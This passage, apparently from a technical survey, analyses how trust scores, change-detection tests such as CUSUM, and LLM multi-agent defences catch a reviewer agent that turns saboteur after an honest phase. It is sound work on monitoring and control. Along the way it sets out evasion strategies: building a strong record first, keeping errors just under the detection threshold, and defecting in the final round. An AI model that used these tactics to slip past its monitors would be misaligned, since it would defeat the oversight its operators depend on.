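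The most lopsided rule comes from *A Prospect Theoretic Approach for Trust Management in IoT Networks* (Salimitari, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2020). Its simulation had 100 connected devices reporting to a central hub over 500 time slots. An adversary tampered with the reports in slots 101 to 150 and 251 to 300. When the first attack ended, an average of all slots still did not reflect it. An exponential average, which works like a forgetting factor, reacted quickly to each attack but recovered just as quickly afterwards.

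Their alternative sets the weights according to the current average and the new slot. Scores run from −1 to 1, with a threshold at 0. When the average is above the threshold and a bad slot arrives, the new slot gets a weight of 0.999 and all earlier slots together get 0.001. When the average is below the threshold and a good slot arrives, the new slot gets only 0.001. One very bad slot can therefore wipe out any amount of good conduct. By my calculation from these weights, it would then take nearly 700 perfect slots to bring the score back to the threshold.

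A reviewer that makes honest mistakes would be below such a threshold almost all the time. Such severe weights suit Salimitari and colleagues' system better than they would suit a code-review team, because each slot in their system pools reports from 100 devices and so provides more evidence than a single vote. They also note that a designer can choose milder weights for networks with more random errors.

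### A team that shares its rewards

All these formulas assume that the company can judge each agent's contribution separately. Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, start from the team's result instead. Several agents answer a question, and a coordinator, which is another language model, combines their answers while taking their credibility scores into account. A judge model then gives the final answer a reward R between −1 and 1 and estimates each agent's share c of the contribution to it. All scores start at a default such as 0.5, and the update is

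new score = old score × (1 + η × c × R)

where η sets the speed of learning. The system never removes an agent. It only changes how much the agent's answer counts.

The worked examples in the paper's appendix follow a slightly different rule. In one, a team of five answered wrongly, so R was −1. The judge assigned two agents 40% of the contribution each, one agent 20% and the other two nothing. The first two lost about 2% of their scores, the agent with 20% stayed where it was, and the two with nothing gained about 2%. Under the printed equation, an agent with no share would not have moved. The numbers fit an update that first subtracts an equal share:

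new score = old score × (1 + η × (c − 0.2) × R)

with η at about 0.1.

Under either rule, a turned agent can keep its trust score even when its sabotage fails. Suppose E argues for a dangerous change at task 80 and the other four reviewers outvote it. The team's decision is right, so R is 1. Under the printed equation, E's score rises if the judge gives it any positive share of the credit, and a 20% share raises the score by 2%. Under the second rule, E's score rises if its share is above 20% and falls if its share is below that.

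A good judge would give E no credit. But the judge has to estimate influence on the result, and an agent that provoked a long and useful discussion did influence it. Ebrahimi and colleagues acknowledge that the contribution score alone does not separate helpful from harmful influence. They rely on the team's reward to do that, and here the reward is positive.

When the sabotage succeeds, the score falls, but slowly. Suppose E has reached the maximum score of 1 and the judge assigns it 40% of the blame for each wrong decision. With η = 0.1, E loses half its score after 17 successful attacks under the printed equation and after 35 under the second rule. If the judge assigns E all the blame, this takes seven and nine attacks, respectively.

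For teams whose members do not communicate, Ebrahimi and colleagues replace the judge's estimate with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a reward. An agent's Shapley value is the average change in the reward when its answer is added to different subsets of the team. An answer that makes the result worse gets a negative value, so E would lose credit even while the team was right. But if E made the team's answer wrong, E's value and the reward could both be negative. Their product would then be positive, so the equation as printed would raise E's score.

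In the main experiments, three of the five agents had instructions to introduce subtle errors. The agents were small models with three to seven billion parameters, and GPT-4o mini was the judge. The credibility system was more accurate than a coordinator that did not see the scores in all but one reported comparison, typically by 5 to 20 percentage points. On one set of school mathematics problems, a team of Qwen 2.5 agents reached 75.5% accuracy, a gain of 10.5 points.

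Simple majority voting did better still on those problems, even though most of the voters were hostile. The adversaries sometimes gave up on sabotage and switched to the right answer after talking to the honest agents.

The results depended heavily on the judge. When Ebrahimi and colleagues replaced GPT-4o mini with the much weaker Llama 3.2 3B, accuracy on the school mathematics problems fell by 54%. GPT-4o mini itself often failed to recognise faulty code. On 50 programming tasks, the credibility system solved 12% to 16%, while a single agent solved 32%. Today's models are much better judges of code, but Ebrahimi and colleagues add that if the judge is good enough to assess every answer, the company might do better to give the judge the task.

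These experiments do not measure lag, because the adversaries were hostile from the first question. The score histories in the main text and the appendices all start there, before any agent has earned credit, so they show how the system separates good agents from bad ones when both start out equal. E, by contrast, would start its sabotage with a score built up over 79 tasks.

### Weights that depend on past mistakes

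Learning theory offers a more principled way to combine advisers. Each adviser starts with the same weight, and the system cuts an adviser's weight by a fixed proportion each time that adviser makes a mistake. The weight depends on the adviser's cumulative loss, the total of its mistakes so far. If no adviser's behavior changes, the combined decisions will soon be almost as good as the best adviser's.

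Suppose each mistake halves a reviewer's weight. Over the first 79 tasks, A, B, C and D make eight mistakes each, and E makes none. Each of the four then has a weight of 1/256, so together they have 1/64, while E still has 1. When E turns, it outvotes the other four combined for six tasks, even if they make no further mistakes, because E's weight takes six mistakes to fall to 1/64.

Here E's lead over the others protects it. If E had also made eight mistakes, all five weights would have been equal at task 80 and the other four could have outvoted it immediately. A saboteur therefore gains most from being the best reviewer on the team. The lead can grow without limit. After 1,000 tasks in which each colleague made 100 mistakes and E none, E could outvote them for 98 tasks.

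Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, proposed a remedy called fixed share. After applying the penalties for each round, the system moves every weight slightly towards the average of the others:

new weight = (1 − α) × own weight + α × average weight of the other agents

With α = 0.01, A to D together always keep at least 1% of the total weight, so E can outvote them for at most six tasks after it turns, however long it has been perfect. An α of 0.01 is also roughly the best choice for one change in 100 rounds.

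Herbster and Warmuth proved that the total loss stays close to that of the best sequence of advisers, where the best adviser may change from one stretch of the run to the next. The extra loss grows with the number of changes, but only logarithmically with the length of the run. This guarantee covers the quality of the team's decisions, so the company cannot use it to identify which agent has turned.

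The redistribution also benefits the saboteur, because once E has lost almost all its weight, it receives a little back in every round. If nobody makes a mistake for 55 rounds, E's weight rises about halfway to an equal share. A larger α would end E's dominance sooner after the onset, but it would also restore E's influence sooner.

### Cheats in online markets

People were exploiting reputation scores long before language models existed. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had built up good ratings by praising each other and making honest sales first. The buyer became suspicious just before paying.

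*Smart Cheaters Do Prosper* (Kerr and Cohen, 2009) describes several weaknesses that such sellers can exploit, three of which apply directly to an agent that turns adversarial late in an interaction.

*The Reputation Lag Attack* uses "reputation lag" to mean a delay in the feedback itself. A seller who starts cheating can continue until the first buyers realise that their goods are not coming. The paper models this formally and lists slow reporting and slow updates among the causes. This delay adds to the lag from the scoring formula. If a security hole takes 14 tasks to be discovered, a score with a forgetting factor of 0.9 takes 7 + 14 = 21 tasks to fall below 0.5, which is exactly how many tasks E has left.

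Value imbalance arises when a trust score counts every transaction equally, whatever its size. A seller can deliver cheap goods honestly and cheat on expensive ones. The enemy in Sobel's model of credibility follows the same strategy.

Exit means cheating just before leaving the market, which is equivalent to defecting in a known last round. No update rule can deter this, so the company can only limit how much damage an agent can do in its final rounds.

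Kerr and Cohen tested two of these attacks in a simulated market with 100 buyers and three groups of 250 sellers: honest ones, ones that cheated at random half the time, and ones that followed a cheating strategy. Buyers found out 14 days after a sale whether it was honest. In the reputation-lag attack, sellers were honest for 45 days, cheated for 15 and then opened new accounts. In the value-imbalance attack, they were honest in small sales and cheated in large ones. The table shows the cheats' average profit as a percentage of an honest seller's, so a figure above 100% means cheating was more profitable than honesty.

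| Trust system | Random cheating | Reputation lag | Value imbalance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tran and Cohen | 121.9% | 138.7% | 146.3% |
| Beta Reputation System | 62.9% | 59.2% | 126.2% |
| TRAVOS | 57.6% | 73.8% | 225.1% |
| Yu and Singh | 82.4% | 269.7% | 199.9% |
| Basic Trunits | 0.0% | 101.2% | 35.3% |

Four of the five systems made random cheating unprofitable, but each of those four failed against at least one strategy. Testing them only against agents that cheat at random would have made them look much safer than they were. The figures come from one run per system, although Kerr and Cohen report that results varied little between runs.

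The Beta Reputation System resisted the reputation-lag attack partly because buyers had already found reliable sellers by the time cheating sellers returned under new names. TRAVOS did much worse than the Beta system against value imbalance, even though their mathematics is similar. Once a TRAVOS buyer has enough experience with a seller, it stops considering other buyers' reports. Kerr and Cohen suggest that this makes the buyer slower to respond when the seller changes.

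Basic Trunits did best against value imbalance because it scales each update to the size of the sale. Sellers must stake enough trust units to cover a sale, and they lose the stake if they cheat. *A Dynamic Framework of Reputation Systems for an Agent Mediated e-market* (Gaur and Sharma, 2011) also makes rewards and penalties proportional to the transaction's value. A code-review team could do the same by giving changes to the payment system more weight in the score. But a seller can still build up surplus trust units during a long honest phase. Kerr and Cohen point out that a seller with more units than its business requires can use the extra units to cheat.

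Thottungal Valapu, Saha and colleagues simulated a late change in *Reward-based Blockchain Infrastructure for 3D IC Supply Chain Provenance* (2024). Their system rates companies that make and sell computer chips. A company's reputation rises by the value of each sound part it sells and falls by a fixed percentage for each defective one. Some simulated companies had a defect rate of 0.1% for 500,000 transactions, then 0.15% or 0.2% for another 500,000.

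The companies that turned bad ended up with scores close to those of companies that had been bad from the start, and Thottungal Valapu and colleagues conclude that an honest phase brings no long-term advantage. They give no figure for the delay, but the formula implies a long one. In another of their simulations, each defect lowered a company's reputation by 0.1% or 1%. At a defect rate of 0.2%, an old reputation would take on the order of 500,000 transactions to wear off with the smaller penalty and 50,000 with the larger. A chip supplier may stay in business that long, but a team that works through 100 tasks will finish well before then.

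### Choosing how much to remember

The table compares the main rules with one that combines the remedies, using a forgetting factor of 0.9 and counting each bad round three times. The last two columns give the typical score over a long run.

| Rule | Bad rounds to fall below 0.5 after 20 honest rounds | After 100 | After 1,000 | Honest agent, 10% errors | Agent that does harm in 40% of rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
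| All rounds count equally | 21 | 101 | 1,001 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Last ten rounds only | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0.83 | 0.58 |
| Forgetting factor 0.9 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 0.83 | 0.58 |
| Bad rounds count ten times | 3 | 11 | 101 | 0.47 | 0.13 |
| Forgetting factor 0.9, bad rounds count three times | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.71 | 0.35 |

The combined rule looks best. It reacts within three rounds, it catches the agent whose actions are harmful in 40% of rounds, and the honest agent's typical score is well above the cut-off. But two errors in a row would take an honest agent from 0.71 to below 0.5. With an error rate of 10%, the chance of two consecutive errors somewhere in 100 tasks is about 60%.

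A longer memory would smooth out such accidents but bring back the lag. With a forgetting factor of 0.9 and equal penalties, an honest agent's score typically varies by about 0.06 around its average, and after a long honest phase the score falls below 0.5 after seven bad rounds. With a factor of 0.99, the score varies by only about 0.02, but the same fall takes 69 bad rounds. The shorter memory also lets a saboteur regain trust sooner if it goes back to behaving well.

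The best compromise depends on how often and how sharply agents change, which the company does not know in advance. Lygizou and Kalles object to forgetting at a fixed rate for this reason, since behaviour changes at different times and speeds. In their own model, each agent monitors its own performance and withdraws when it gets worse. That can help when an agent has become less competent, but they assume agents are honest, and a saboteur would not withdraw.

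The company could also keep two scores, one with a long memory and one with a short one, and investigate when they diverge. At task 86, after seven bad votes, E's score over all rounds would still be 0.91, while its score with a forgetting factor of 0.9 would have just dropped below 0.5. A reviewer that had always been mediocre would usually have similar scores on both. The gap depends on the order of E's good and bad rounds, so it gives information about when E changed that neither score gives alone.

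## Detecting the moment of change, and the delay no test can avoid

Suppose one reviewer errs in 16% of tasks throughout, while agent E errs in 10% of tasks up to task 79 and in 40% from task 80 on. After 100 tasks, both have made about 16 errors, so their average error rates hardly differ. The company might keep the steady reviewer as mediocre but useful. It would want to know quickly that E had changed, and when.

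Statisticians call this problem change detection. Xie (2026) argues in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* that operators of language models should watch for such changes after release, because the models, their users and their tools keep changing.

### The CUSUM rule

E. S. Page, a statistician at Cambridge, published the standard method in 1954 for quality control. Its name, CUSUM, is short for "cumulative sum". Each round adds a log-likelihood ratio, the logarithm of how much more probable the outcome is after the change than before it. With E's error rates, the two possible scores are

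error: ln(0.4 / 0.1) ≈ +1.39

correct vote: ln(0.6 / 0.9) ≈ −0.41

The company adds up these scores but never lets the sum fall below zero, and it raises an alarm when the sum reaches a threshold h:

S(t) = max(0, S(t − 1) + score(t))

On average, an honest round lowers the sum by 0.23 (unless the sum is already zero), and a round after the onset raises it by 0.31. In the run below, the threshold is 5, and E makes one honest mistake shortly before it turns adversarial at task 80.

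| Task | E's vote | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| 76 | Correct | 0 |
| 77 | Error | 1.39 |
| 78 | Correct | 0.98 |
| 79 | Correct | 0.58 |
| 80 | Error | 1.96 |
| 81 | Correct | 1.56 |
| 82 | Correct | 1.15 |
| 83 | Error | 2.54 |
| 84 | Correct | 2.13 |
| 85 | Error | 3.52 |
| 86 | Correct | 3.11 |
| 87 | Correct | 2.71 |
| 88 | Error | 4.09 |
| 89 | Correct | 3.69 |
| 90 | Error | 5.07, alarm |

The alarm comes after five bad votes, with a detection delay of ten rounds. E is caught a little sooner than usual. At this threshold, the test takes about 15 tasks on average to catch a reviewer whose rate of bad votes has risen from 10% to 40%, and it raises a false alarm against an honest reviewer about once in 1,300 tasks.

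A lower threshold detects changes sooner but also flags more honest agents. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a simulated series whose average rises at observation 500 by a tenth of its normal spread, which is too little to see on a plot. CUSUM detected the change 60 observations later with a threshold of 2, but would have raised a false alarm at observation 112 with a threshold of 1.

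The sum also gives a rough date for the change. The usual rule places the onset just after the sum was last at zero, and *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) applies this rule to hostile text inside prompts. For E, the rule gives task 77, which is three tasks too early because the honest mistake came so soon before the real onset. An investigator should therefore treat the date as a starting point and re-examine votes on both sides of it.

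### Why a long honest phase buys no credit

Without the floor at zero, 79 honest tasks would take the sum to about −18. E could then vote badly for almost 60 tasks before the sum returned to zero. A plain average of past conduct has the same problem. With the floor, the sum is never below zero at the onset, whether E has been honest for 79 tasks or 7,900.

Xie and colleagues show that, with the floor, the sum after each round equals the largest total that any choice of starting round would give. In effect, CUSUM tries every possible onset, including "no change yet", and keeps the one that best fits the record, so good rounds before that onset don't affect the sum.

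An honest agent's recent mistakes count against it. Without the error at task 77, E's sum would have been zero at the onset and only 4.50 after task 90, too low for an alarm. A perfect record just before turning therefore delays a saboteur's detection by only a few rounds, however long the record is.

### The shortest possible delay

Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, worked out how quickly any test could react. He judged each test by its worst-case average delay: the average for the least convenient onset, after the least convenient history. He compared only tests whose average time to a false alarm was at least γ rounds. For large γ, the best achievable delay is approximately

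ln γ / D

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average score per round once the behaviour has changed. For a rise from 10% to 40%,

D = 0.4 × ln(0.4 / 0.1) + 0.6 × ln(0.6 / 0.9) ≈ 0.31

The formula divides the ln γ units of evidence needed to raise an alarm by the D units that each round after the onset adds on average. At one false alarm per 1,000 rounds, ln γ is 6.9 and the delay is about 22 rounds. If E's error rate jumps to 90%, D is 1.76 and the delay is about 4 rounds.

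Lorden proved that CUSUM reaches this limit as false alarms become very rare. Moustakides (1986), in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, then proved that at any given false-alarm rate, no other test using the same verdicts has a shorter worst-case delay, provided both behaviours are known and rounds are independent.

The formula is a first-order approximation. It describes how the delay grows as γ grows and leaves out terms that stay constant, which still matter at one false alarm per 1,000 rounds. Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2026), in *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, discuss a closer pair of approximations:

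delay ≈ (h − 1 + e^−h) / D

time between false alarms ≈ (e^h − h − 1) / D′

where D′ is the average amount by which an honest round lowers the score. The table applies both versions to a reviewer that starts with an error rate of 10%, at one false alarm per 1,000 rounds. The last column multiplies the closer estimate by the rise in the error rate.

| Error rate after the onset | First-order delay | Closer estimate | Extra errors before the alarm |
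|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 565 rounds | 143 rounds | 7 |
| 20% | 156 rounds | 62 rounds | 6 |
| 40% | 22 rounds | 14 rounds | 4 |
| 90% | 4 rounds | 4 rounds | 3 |

If E errs on 40% of tasks, a realistic target is to detect it after 14 of its 21 remaining tasks. At 20%, E would probably finish the episode undetected, but it would make only about two more errors in those 21 tasks than an honest reviewer. In a long episode, a patient saboteur does more total harm by staying subtle.

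Ramtin and colleagues study the extreme case, in which the adversary knows how many false alarms the defender will tolerate and picks a change small enough to match. The detection delay can then grow in proportion to γ rather than its logarithm. An honest agent might well set off a false alarm in the time it takes to detect such an adversary.

Making false alarms ten times rarer adds comparatively little delay, about seven rounds at 40%. The company may need that reduction, because five reviewers voting on 100 tasks cast 500 votes per episode. At one false alarm per 1,000 votes, it would see an average of one every two episodes.

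### The last round

Suppose E votes honestly through task 99 and betrays the team at task 100. Any score used to set E's influence at task 100 can draw only on the first 99 tasks, when E behaved exactly like an honest reviewer. A rule that shut E out would therefore shut out honest reviewers just as often. This holds for an average, a forgetting factor, CUSUM and any other method that relies only on past outcomes.

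When the onset is task 80, E's first bad vote gets through for the same reason, but the company can still react and limit the later damage. It can't do this after task 100 because there are no more votes.

Only evidence from the round itself can help. The Shewhart chart, an older method than CUSUM, uses one observation at a time. Xie and colleagues report that, for a given false-alarm rate, it has the best chance of catching a change in the round in which it occurs. For the code reviewers, using it would mean flagging every error. If E turned adversarial in the last round and had a 40% error rate, this would catch E four times in ten, but it would also flag honest reviewers in one round out of ten. Flagging prevents harm only if the audit finishes before the vote takes effect.

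### When nobody knows what E will do after turning

The scores +1.39 and −0.41 are based on an assumed new error rate of 40% for E. If the actual rate is 90%, the same scores still work well, because four straight errors set off the alarm. If it is 20%, the sum falls by about 0.05 per round on average, so only a chance run of errors will set off the alarm. The sum rises on average only when the error rate is above about 23%, so a saboteur that knows the scores can stay just below that rate.

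One remedy is to design the test for the mildest change that would matter. *Minimax Robust Quickest Change Detection* (2009) shows when such a test has the best guarantee over a range of possible behaviours. The test will, however, detect a larger change more slowly than a test designed for that change would.

A generalised likelihood-ratio test estimates the new error rate from the record, so the company doesn't have to guess it in advance. After each round, the test searches every possible onset and new error rate for the pair that best explains the data. For E after task 90, the best fit is an onset at task 77 and an error rate of 43%, with a score of 5.10. The company then knows roughly when E changed and by how much.

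But when the method has more explanations to choose from, it can fit chance patterns more easily, so the threshold must be higher to keep false alarms equally rare. The method also needs past verdicts, not just the current sum. Xie and colleagues describe versions that save computation by searching only a recent window, but too short a window would miss a small change that needs many rounds to show.

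### When normal behaviour also changes

The tests so far also assume that the company knows E's honest error rate. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) shows that this rate can be hard to learn. In its long conversations, the models' answers started to get worse at the first turn, so no early period could serve as a baseline.

Even in versions of the experiment without this background decline, detection rules did not carry over between models. A CUSUM rule developed on GPT-4o mini caught 6 of 18 drifting conversations on Llama 3 70B and 1 of 18 on Gemma 3 12B within 33 turns. Another rule caught 11 on Llama and 16 on Gemma, but it also raised alarms in 6 and 3, respectively, of the 12 conversations with no scheduled drift.

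A monitor could keep re-estimating what is normal. Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, tested this on five GPT-4o mini agents that answered one another's questions. The correct answers to some questions changed over time, so the agents had to keep learning. From round 400, one agent began to answer with a fixed phrase instead of the information it had, increasingly often, until the phrase made up 75% of its answers.

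A monitor with fixed limits kept flagging ordinary learning. One that reset its limits from the latest 200 rounds avoided this and caught the agent when it took no more than ten rounds to turn adversarial. When the agent took 800 rounds, the limits shifted along with its behavior and the monitor mostly missed the change, while the honest agents' accuracy slowly fell. Helm and colleagues point out that CUSUM has the same weakness if its baseline comes from recent data. They conjecture that no monitor can both accept all honest learning and catch every slow adversary.

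The trade-off is milder for the code reviewers, because the company counts only errors, not every change. A reviewer that learns should make fewer errors, so a company using a fixed baseline of 10% would not penalize it for improving, but would penalize a reviewer whose work got harder.

Where the honest error rate is uncertain, the company can also start by setting the average delay it will accept, then make false alarms as rare as possible. *Sequential Change-Point Detection When Unknown Parameters Are Present in the Pre-Change Distribution* (Mei, 2006) takes this approach, which reverses the usual problem. By the formulas above, if the error rate rises from 10% to 40%, accepting an average delay of ten rounds means about one false alarm in 240 rounds. The company might well accept that with 21 tasks left.

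### Hard tasks, shared errors and unreliable verdicts

If an honest reviewer errs on 30% of difficult changes, its sum rises by an average of 0.13 per round during a long run of them and eventually sets off a false alarm. Xie and colleagues describe a CUSUM that scores each round according to its circumstances. An error on an easy change, where honest reviewers fail 2% of the time and a saboteur perhaps 35%, would add 2.86 to the sum. An error on a hard change, where the rates are perhaps 30% and 60%, would add only 0.69. The company has to rate each change's difficulty before it sees the votes, preferably without asking E.

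Errors also cluster. If E misunderstands one module, three wrong votes on that module are closer to one piece of evidence than three, and a test that treats them as independent will flag honest agents too often. Because reviewers running on the same model may share blind spots, an error that E makes alone is more suspicious than one that all five make, unless E persuaded the others.

The accuracy of the auditor's verdicts matters even more. Suppose the auditor is wrong in 20% of rounds, in either direction. An honest reviewer then appears to err in 26% of tasks and a turned one in 44%. Because the two are much harder to tell apart, the expected delay rises from 14 rounds to about 44, even with scores recalculated to account for the auditor's errors.

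In *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, Itkin (2026) compared actual detection delays with the theoretical minimum on real language-model output. The task was to detect when a model's text stops being faithful to its source, checking one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At one false alarm per 100 tokens, Lorden's formula gives a minimum delay of about 1.3 tokens. The best detectors caught under a third of the onsets, and took 11 to 13 tokens to catch those. When each miss was counted as the longest possible delay, the average was 56 to 66 tokens.

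Itkin traces much of the gap to the score. The score captured less than a quarter of the information the measured features seemed to contain, and recalibrating it did not help. About two-thirds of the best detector's advantage over a simple one came from judging each token better, and about a quarter came from adding up evidence over time. If code review is similar, the company would gain more from a better auditor than from a better way to sum its verdicts.

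The same experiment shows that the formulas can be inaccurate when successive scores are strongly correlated. The formula for independent scores predicted a delay of 5.9 tokens and the standard correction for correlation predicted about 126, but the actual delay was 11.5. A company should therefore set its threshold by replaying recorded runs of honest agents, and use the formulas only as a rough guide.

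Late verdicts delay CUSUM just as they delay trust scores. A vote that nobody has checked yet should not count as correct, because that would subtract 0.41 from the sum for what may be an undiscovered hole. The company can leave the score for that task blank, fill it in when the verdict arrives and recompute the sum from that task onward.

### A probability instead of an alarm

Bayesian methods give the probability that E has already turned. They need a prior guess ρ, the chance that an honest agent turns in any given round. Xie and colleagues describe the classic version, which Shiryaev developed. In terms of odds, its update is

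new odds = (old odds + ρ) / (1 − ρ) × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is 4 for an error and 2/3 for a correct vote. If the run in the table follows a series of correct votes and ρ is 1 in 100, the probability that E has turned is 6% after task 79, 24% after task 80, 65% after task 85 and 91% after task 90.

With ρ at 1 in 1,000, the same votes give a probability of only 46% after task 90. Nobody has good data on how often deployed agents turn, so the company can't know which figure is closer to the truth. The probability is still useful for ranking agents, or for seeing how strongly a decision depends on the guess for ρ.

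The calculation also leaves the date of the change uncertain. With ρ at 1 in 100, and given that E has turned, the most probable onset is task 77, at about 19%. The true onset, task 80, has a probability of about 10%, and the probability that E turned before task 77 is well over a third. That is a good reason to re-audit more of E's earlier votes than the alarm alone would suggest.

*Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) extends the idea to unknown behaviour and repeated changes. The method tracks the run length, the number of rounds since the last change. After each round, every possible run either grows by one or ends, with a probability set in advance. The method keeps a separate tally for each possible run, such as five errors in the last 11 tasks, and raises or lowers the run's weight according to how well its tally predicted the next vote.

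The method suits an agent whose trigger comes and goes, because it can begin a new run each time. It requires a guess about how often changes happen, and it assumes that rounds within a run are independent and follow the same distribution. A cluster of difficult tasks could therefore look like a new run.

### Covering the rounds that detection misses

Even under ideal conditions, no test of past outcomes can be expected to stop an agent in the first rounds after it turns. In one simulation of a reputation system for agent teams (*DART*, 2026), the three hostile agents stayed in the team for 2, 11 and 20 rounds after the attack period began. Yang and colleagues divide defences into those that restrict a system before it acts, those that intervene while it acts and those that contain or repair the damage. Trust scores and change detection can help with later rounds, but the first harmful rounds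 require another defence.

At an error rate of 40% and an expected delay of 14 tasks, E casts five or six bad votes before the alarm, and the company should be able to survive that many. It could require more than one approval for every change, keep E away from passwords and payment code it does not need for its work, and release new code to a few users first. If the company can undo any change from the last 20 or 30 tasks, most alarms will come while the damage is still reversible.

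Some acts are too harmful to allow such a delay, for example deleting the only copy of a database or sending a secret key to an outsider. These acts, and consequential votes near the end of an episode, need a prior check that does not depend on E's record, such as an automated test, an independent reviewer or a person. A team that gives its most trusted reviewer the riskiest changes in the last few tasks is relying on that reviewer's record instead.

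The response to an alarm matters as much as its timing. *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026) describes a monitor that gave the agent a safety reminder when it detected signs of danger. On one benchmark, the monitor flagged every attack, but a quarter of them still succeeded.

Xie lists stronger responses, including audits, human review and switching off a feature. The company can match the response to the strength of the evidence. If an alarm only triggers a closer audit of E's votes, one false alarm per 100 rounds may be tolerable, and the expected delay at 40% falls from 14 tasks to seven or eight. The company can wait for the higher threshold before isolating E, and hold back E's approvals during the audit.

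## Defences built for teams of language models

Researchers have built trust scores and baselines of normal behaviour into defences for teams of language models. Some of these defences block a single message from a suspect agent, some remove the agent, and others reduce its permissions or influence. An agent that stays on the team long after it turns adversarial may do little harm if another part of the system blocks its messages.

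### Blocking the message and removing the sender

DynaTrust, whose trust score and replacement rule appeared earlier, also checks every instruction that one agent sends to another. A small language model, a compressed version of Mistral 7B, first rates how likely the instruction is to be harmful. Clearly harmless instructions go through at once. The rest go to a jury of agents whose roles fit the subject and whose trust scores are high enough. Each juror gives a risk rating and a level of confidence, both between 0 and 1. A rating above 0.85 counts as a vote to block, and the system computes

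risk = total weight of the jurors who vote to block / total weight of all jurors

A juror's weight is its trust score multiplied by its confidence. Suppose jurors A, B and C judge a message from agent E. Their weights are 0.81, 0.40 and 0.54, and only A and C vote to block. The risk is their share of the total weight, which is 1.35 / 1.75, or 0.77. The verdict also updates E's trust score, and it counts for more in critical work such as writing code.

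Li and colleagues tested DynaTrust on teams that wrote code, using four software frameworks and five models. When triggered, some of the coding agents inserted hostile instructions or code adapted from AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests. They compared DynaTrust with defences including AgentShield, which audits each interaction without memory of earlier ones, and a strict rule that isolates an agent the first time it fails a check.

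| Defence | Attacks stopped | Ordinary tasks completed | Ordinary tasks wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 85.4% | – |
| AgentShield | 48.7% | – | – |
| Immediate isolation | 94.8% | 66.5% | 15.3% |
| DynaTrust | 92.4% | 84.9% | 2.2% |

The figures for stopped attacks exclude the roughly 7% of attacks that the models refused without help. Immediate isolation stopped slightly more attacks than DynaTrust, but teams using it completed far fewer of their ordinary tasks.

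Li and colleagues attribute DynaTrust's lead over AgentShield to its memory of past behaviour. Their tests with parts of the system switched off only partly support this explanation. The next table shows those results averaged over the 20 combinations of framework and model.

| Version of DynaTrust | Attacks stopped | Ordinary tasks wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| First check only | 7% | 1% |
| Jury only | 41% | 15% |
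| Everything except the trust history | 80% | 7% |
| Complete system | 92% | 2% |

Without the trust history, DynaTrust still stopped 80% of attacks, far more than AgentShield. The history stopped another 12% of attacks and prevented about two-thirds of the false flags. Most of the protection therefore came from judging messages one at a time, which may be easier with material adapted from AdvBench than with a subtle security hole.

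Li and colleagues also followed one hostile coder through a run of 100 turns that included 20 attacks. Its trust score dropped sharply at turns 7 and 34 and partly recovered in between. The score did not fall below the threshold of 0.3 until turn 69, so the agent stayed on the team for 62 turns after the first sharp drop. Li and colleagues present this delay as a strength. The message checks can still block attacks during that time, but when they miss one, the system records it as good conduct and raises the attacker's trust score.

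This agent was already attacking by turn 7, so it had hardly any honest phase. E would probably last longer after it turns, because DynaTrust never discounts old evidence and E has 79 clean audits by then. If a failed audit counts ten times as much as a clean one, E's score falls below 0.3 only after 19 failures, at task 98.

### A window of five tasks

*DART*, the reputation system mentioned in the previous section, removes agents on the basis of their latest work alone. After each task, it computes an anomaly score:

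0.30 × failure + 0.25 × (1 − quality) + 0.25 × (1 − verification) + 0.10 × skill mismatch + 0.10 × lateness

Every term lies between 0 and 1. GPT-4o rates the quality, and the verification score comes from tests, known answers or similar checks. The system permanently removes any agent whose average over its last five tasks reaches 0.65.

The researchers simulated 19 honest agents and three adversaries over 150 rounds. All three adversaries behaved honestly until round 30.

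| Share of outputs corrupted from round 30 | Removed in round | Detection delay |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 32 | 2 rounds |
| 70% | 41 | 11 rounds |
| 60% | 50 | 20 rounds |

The system removed no honest agents. The team's success rate fell from 100% before the attack to 87.6% in rounds 30 to 64, and then recovered to 99.8%.

The formula explains why the two intermittent adversaries lasted longer. An output that fails every check but arrives on time scores about 0.8, so an agent that corrupts 60% of its outputs averages about 0.5, well below the cut-off of 0.65. The system removes the agent only when at least four of its last five outputs happen to be corrupted, which is true of about a third of all five-task windows.

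A longer window makes such a cluster much rarer. With 20 tasks, at least 16 would have to be corrupt, which happens in only about 5% of windows. This probably explains much of the increase in average delay that *DART* reports from a separate set of simulations, from 6.1 rounds with a window of three tasks to 48.0 rounds with a window of 20. The adversary's average was below the cut-off, so a more accurate estimate of it was less likely to cross the cut-off.

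Lowering the cut-off to 0.35 shortened the delay to 7.3 rounds, but the system removed 13.2% of honest agents. With cut-offs of 0.55 or more, it removed no honest agents, but the delay rose to as much as 15.7 rounds.

The simulation did not test an adversary that had built up much trust. At round 30, the adversary that corrupted everything had a reputation of 0.50, the neutral value every agent starts with. In a longer run without adversaries, honest agents reached 0.75 to 0.80. A higher reputation might not have delayed removal, because the removal rule uses only the last five tasks.

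Reputation also has little influence on who gets the work. The system assigns tasks at random, with probabilities that depend on skill, reputation and workload. If these three factors have equal weight, an agent whose reputation falls from 0.80 to almost zero still gets about four-fifths of its former share of tasks. Removal and verification therefore provided most of the protection. Verification stopped 99.3% of the corrupted outputs before other agents could use them, so the adversaries did limited damage even while they remained on the team. A security hole that passes every available test would get past verification and also lower the anomaly score.

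### Agreeable but wrong

An agent that has turned adversarial may still be punctual, cooperative and articulate, so a single rating that combines these qualities with correctness could stay high. In *DART*, for example, GPT-4o might give a high quality rating to a well-written review that reaches the wrong conclusion.

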